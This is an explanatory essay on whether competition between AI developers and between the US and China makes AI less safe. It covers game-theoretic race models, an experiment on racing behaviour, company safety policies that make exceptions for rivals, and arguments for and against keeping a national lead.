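People who want a slowdown think that rushing itself makes AI dangerous. Theory mostly supports them when rivals are close together and each strongly fears the other's victory, but in theory a clear leader has room to be careful. Real-world evidence is more limited, and much of it concerns competition among American companies rather than competition with China.

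### The dangers of talk, racing and victory

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished three dangers that people often treat as one. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments suspicious of each other and may start a real one. An actual race can lead developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely. If one side wins, a single government or company could end up with too much power. Safer engineering would not remove this last danger, since an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could help the owner dominate everyone else.

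Eight years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, listed different dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. All three come from racing itself. They doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence and fear that American rhetoric could goad it into starting. They say less about the danger of victory, though they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

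Rendall and colleagues think war is possible partly because governments cannot count each other's AI the way they count planes or missiles. Each side might overrate its own chances of winning, or fear that the other would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. Another risk is that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack rivals to stop them from building it.

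They argue that a race could cause a loss of control by leaving less time to learn how to make AI do what people intend and by drawing money away from that work. They say it would also encourage secrecy and make the two countries less willing to do safety research together. They support these points mostly with other scholars' arguments rather than measurements. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it does not show that racing adds to the danger.

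The harm done by talk of a race alone is harder to establish. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from Cambridge University whose contributors fear that race framing can become self-fulfilling, even if it is inaccurate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the framing crowds out useful policy, and traces American fears to China's 2017 AI plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that said the country was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history." The sponsorship shows who wanted the idea to spread, but not what harm it did. The best evidence of harm is still the few decisions that officials justified by citing the race, such as Trump's delay of the AI order in May 2026.

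### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The best-known argument that racing reduces safety is a mathematical one, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a certain capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ (the Greek letter mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
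3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

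Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

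s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, a capability range of 1 and full enmity, the safety level is 0.5, so the race is as likely to end in disaster as in success. If enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83 and the chance of disaster falls to about 17 percent. When enmity is 0.5 or below, both teams take every precaution. Adding a third team lowers safety, to 0.33 at full enmity. A larger capability range raises safety because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

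Race framing would act through enmity, the model's e. If officials persuade their colleagues that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, they have set e at 1. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that whoever comes second loses. Officials may sincerely believe that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic, and they may be right about what China would do with it, but in the model enmity raises the risk of disaster just as much when it is justified.

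### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams and a capability range of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 17% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 58% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 48% |

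A team that knows it is weak gambles by dropping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, again with a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, for example, its safety level is only 0.3.

The United States and China are probably closer to the last row than the first, since anyone can test either country's released models. In that row, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.6 still helps, but much less than the simplest case suggests.

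Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams, unlike those in their model, may be unsure of one another's capability, fear some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions as the race goes on. The model also has no government that could make every team follow the same rule. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. That last assumption is too pessimistic for some uses, because a bank or an air force may adopt a well-tested system sooner than an untested one, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued. The model shows how racing could make AI less safe, but its percentages are not forecasts.

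### When a leader can afford to wait

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. They gave two countries a choice between racing toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Depending on how much the countries fear a catastrophe and how far apart they are, the game can end in four ways:

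- Both countries pause because a catastrophe would cost more than either could gain by racing.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it could trust the other to do so, but may race if it can't.
- The leader pauses from a position of strength, while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

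In the last case, the leader's caution does not make everyone safe, because the other country still takes the risk. Roussel and colleagues also found that a pause is easier to sustain if losing the race is less terrible, which agrees with the 2013 result on enmity. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The paper's conclusion depends on the assumption that a catastrophe could be bad enough to outweigh victory, and people who think the risk is tiny will not accept it.

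*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also models a race in which the leader can pause. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, the leader stops at a certain distance beyond what is safe and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At risk levels in between, the firms may keep racing or keep holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

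In the 2026 model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information. In their 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so a team that knows how its rivals stand can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms in the 2026 model can watch and respond to each other, which gives each a reason to keep showing restraint. The newer model fits AI development better in this respect, and it supports talks in which the two governments share more information.

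### One careful company or a rule for all

Caution by the leading laboratory may not reduce the risk much if its rivals keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI laboratories between the point where AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories reach the second point in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

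These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates of the danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research were much less productive, waiting would achieve less, and people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

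Two of Gan's results depend less on the exact numbers. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates, so all of them go faster than they would if they decided together. When one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. If every laboratory used a quarter of its compute for safety, instead of the 5 percent Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. That is a large improvement,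 but slowing down would reduce the risk far more in the model.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Governments and companies may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple race on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

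The researchers had predicted that a higher limit would make people more careful, but players facing 60 and 90 percent behaved about the same. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, a result that held up well. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker and depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

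The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every pair played in a race, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful if nobody had called it one. Still, it gives some support to the fear that one competitor's recklessness spreads to others, even among people who don't especially like risk.

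### Company policies with an exception for rivals

AI companies have written the same kind of response into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, says the company may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to do this only after confirming that the risks had changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

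Anthropic's policy once contained a similar exception. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful AI models whenever its safeguards were not ready. The new policy called for a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, which is close to what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The policy offers much less protection when several companies are level, which is when most of the models of racing predict the greatest danger.

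The argument for such exceptions is that one company's safeguards achieve little once customers can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. That is reasonable if the rival's system is equally capable and equally easy to obtain. But a second unsafe product can still give more people the ability, and each company could cite another's exception to justify its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rivals would, if kept, limit this weakening of safeguards.

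OpenAI's exception applies to any frontier developer, so either an American or a Chinese release could trigger it. An American company is more likely to release the first model with a new and dangerous ability because Chinese companies are months behind. A Chinese open-weight model with the same ability might follow four to seven months later, and users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. An American company might then have a fair argument for relaxing its safeguards on an old model, but not on its newest one, which no Chinese company could match. For the most advanced models, the most important competitor is therefore usually another American company.

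Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also puts much of the blame on business. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial pressure could set off a race to the bottom and make AI more dangerous (Amodei, 2026). He called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited China mainly as a reason to build AI at all, since refusing could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers."

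Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei in a reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but agrees with him about the commercial race. Karpf describes a few technology companies competing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A common speed limit could help the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason to let someone other than Amodei write the rule, but it doesn't mean the rule would be bad for the public.

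The race with China still affects this commercial competition by giving politicians a reason not to impose a common rule. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump, who insisted that September, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The companies might have slowed down together if Washington had required it, but their accord left each free to go as fast as it liked.

### Why Paul Scharre rejects the term "arms race"

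Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that countries are competing over AI but thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he argued that the phrase reflects "a mistaken view of the risks from AI" and creates new risks. He thought believing it was in a race endangered each country more than falling behind did, because that belief could lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

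Scharre argued in the Texas National Security Review in 2021 that competition in AI was not an arms race. In an arms race, countries raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and AI was still a tiny part of defense budgets. AI is also a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, and a country can add it to a truck or a payroll system without threatening anyone.

But Scharre still worried that competition would lead armed forces to cut short the testing of new systems, for fear that an enemy would field its own first. This can happen even if spending doesn't surge and the enemy is moving slowly, so rejecting the phrase "arms race" doesn't resolve the worry. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, which is the kind of decision he had warned about, although the Pentagon had begun cutting its testing staff before issuing the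 strategy.

His point about language has practical value. An official who thinks of AI as an arms race will ask how to get ahead of China in everything. Thinking of it as a general-purpose technology makes it possible to ask which military uses need speed and which need more testing.

### The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to stay ahead also appeal to safety. They argue that caution takes time, which only a country with a comfortable lead can spare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who urged America to reach superintelligence first, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right. For example, it could stop for a few months to study a worrying model without letting China overtake it.

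Anthropic has made a similar case for keeping China well behind. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by stopping the evasion of export controls and the distillation of American models. It thinks this lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. The measures would protect Anthropic's business as well. In January 2026, Semafor reported Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

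The 2013 model supports this position. When teams know one another's capability, the leader's safety level rises with its lead. Roussel and colleagues also find that the danger is greatest when countries are nearly tied. If export controls keep China further behind, American companies should have less need to cut corners on safety. This also counts against Abiri's claim that giving up rules for speed would not improve security, at least if the country later spends the time gained on safety.

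However, the leader's safety also depends on enmity. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, safety does not change under the formula. Chip controls could have this effect if Chinese leaders took them as proof that Washington meant to dominate their country. Supporters therefore have the strongest case for protecting the lead in ways that threaten China least, such as improving security at American laboratories.

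The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. Amodei's call for a slower pace is evidence that at least one leading company might do so, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. U.S. officials have been less willing. They have called for the largest possible lead, and Trump cut the proposed period for government access to new models from 90 days to 30.

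America's lead over China is also held by several competing companies. Suppose the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one but only one month ahead of the next American one. The leading developer can wait at most a month before an American rival catches up, however far behind China is. To use the rest of the national lead for safety, the companies would need an enforceable agreement or a federal rule covering all of them. Amodei (2026) seems to accept this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

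Rendall and colleagues also object that under Aschenbrenner's plan, China might attack before America could finish, or refuse American safety rules even after losing. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. That judgment is somewhat harsh, because Trump's June memorandum required national security agencies to use controllable AI systems. But the memorandum doesn't require companies to slow down if they can't meet that standard.

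They want the United States to prioritize AI safety, both alone and with other countries, instead of racing. An important first step, in their view, would be to invite Chinese experts to existing international AI safety forums. They also favor sharing the results of American safety research, even with China, and point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States did not have to trust the Soviet Union to benefit, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. Some AI safety methods could also make a rival's models more useful, so officials would have to choose what to share. But if American researchers found a reliable way to keep a powerful system under control, they would have good reason to want Chinese laboratories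 to use it.
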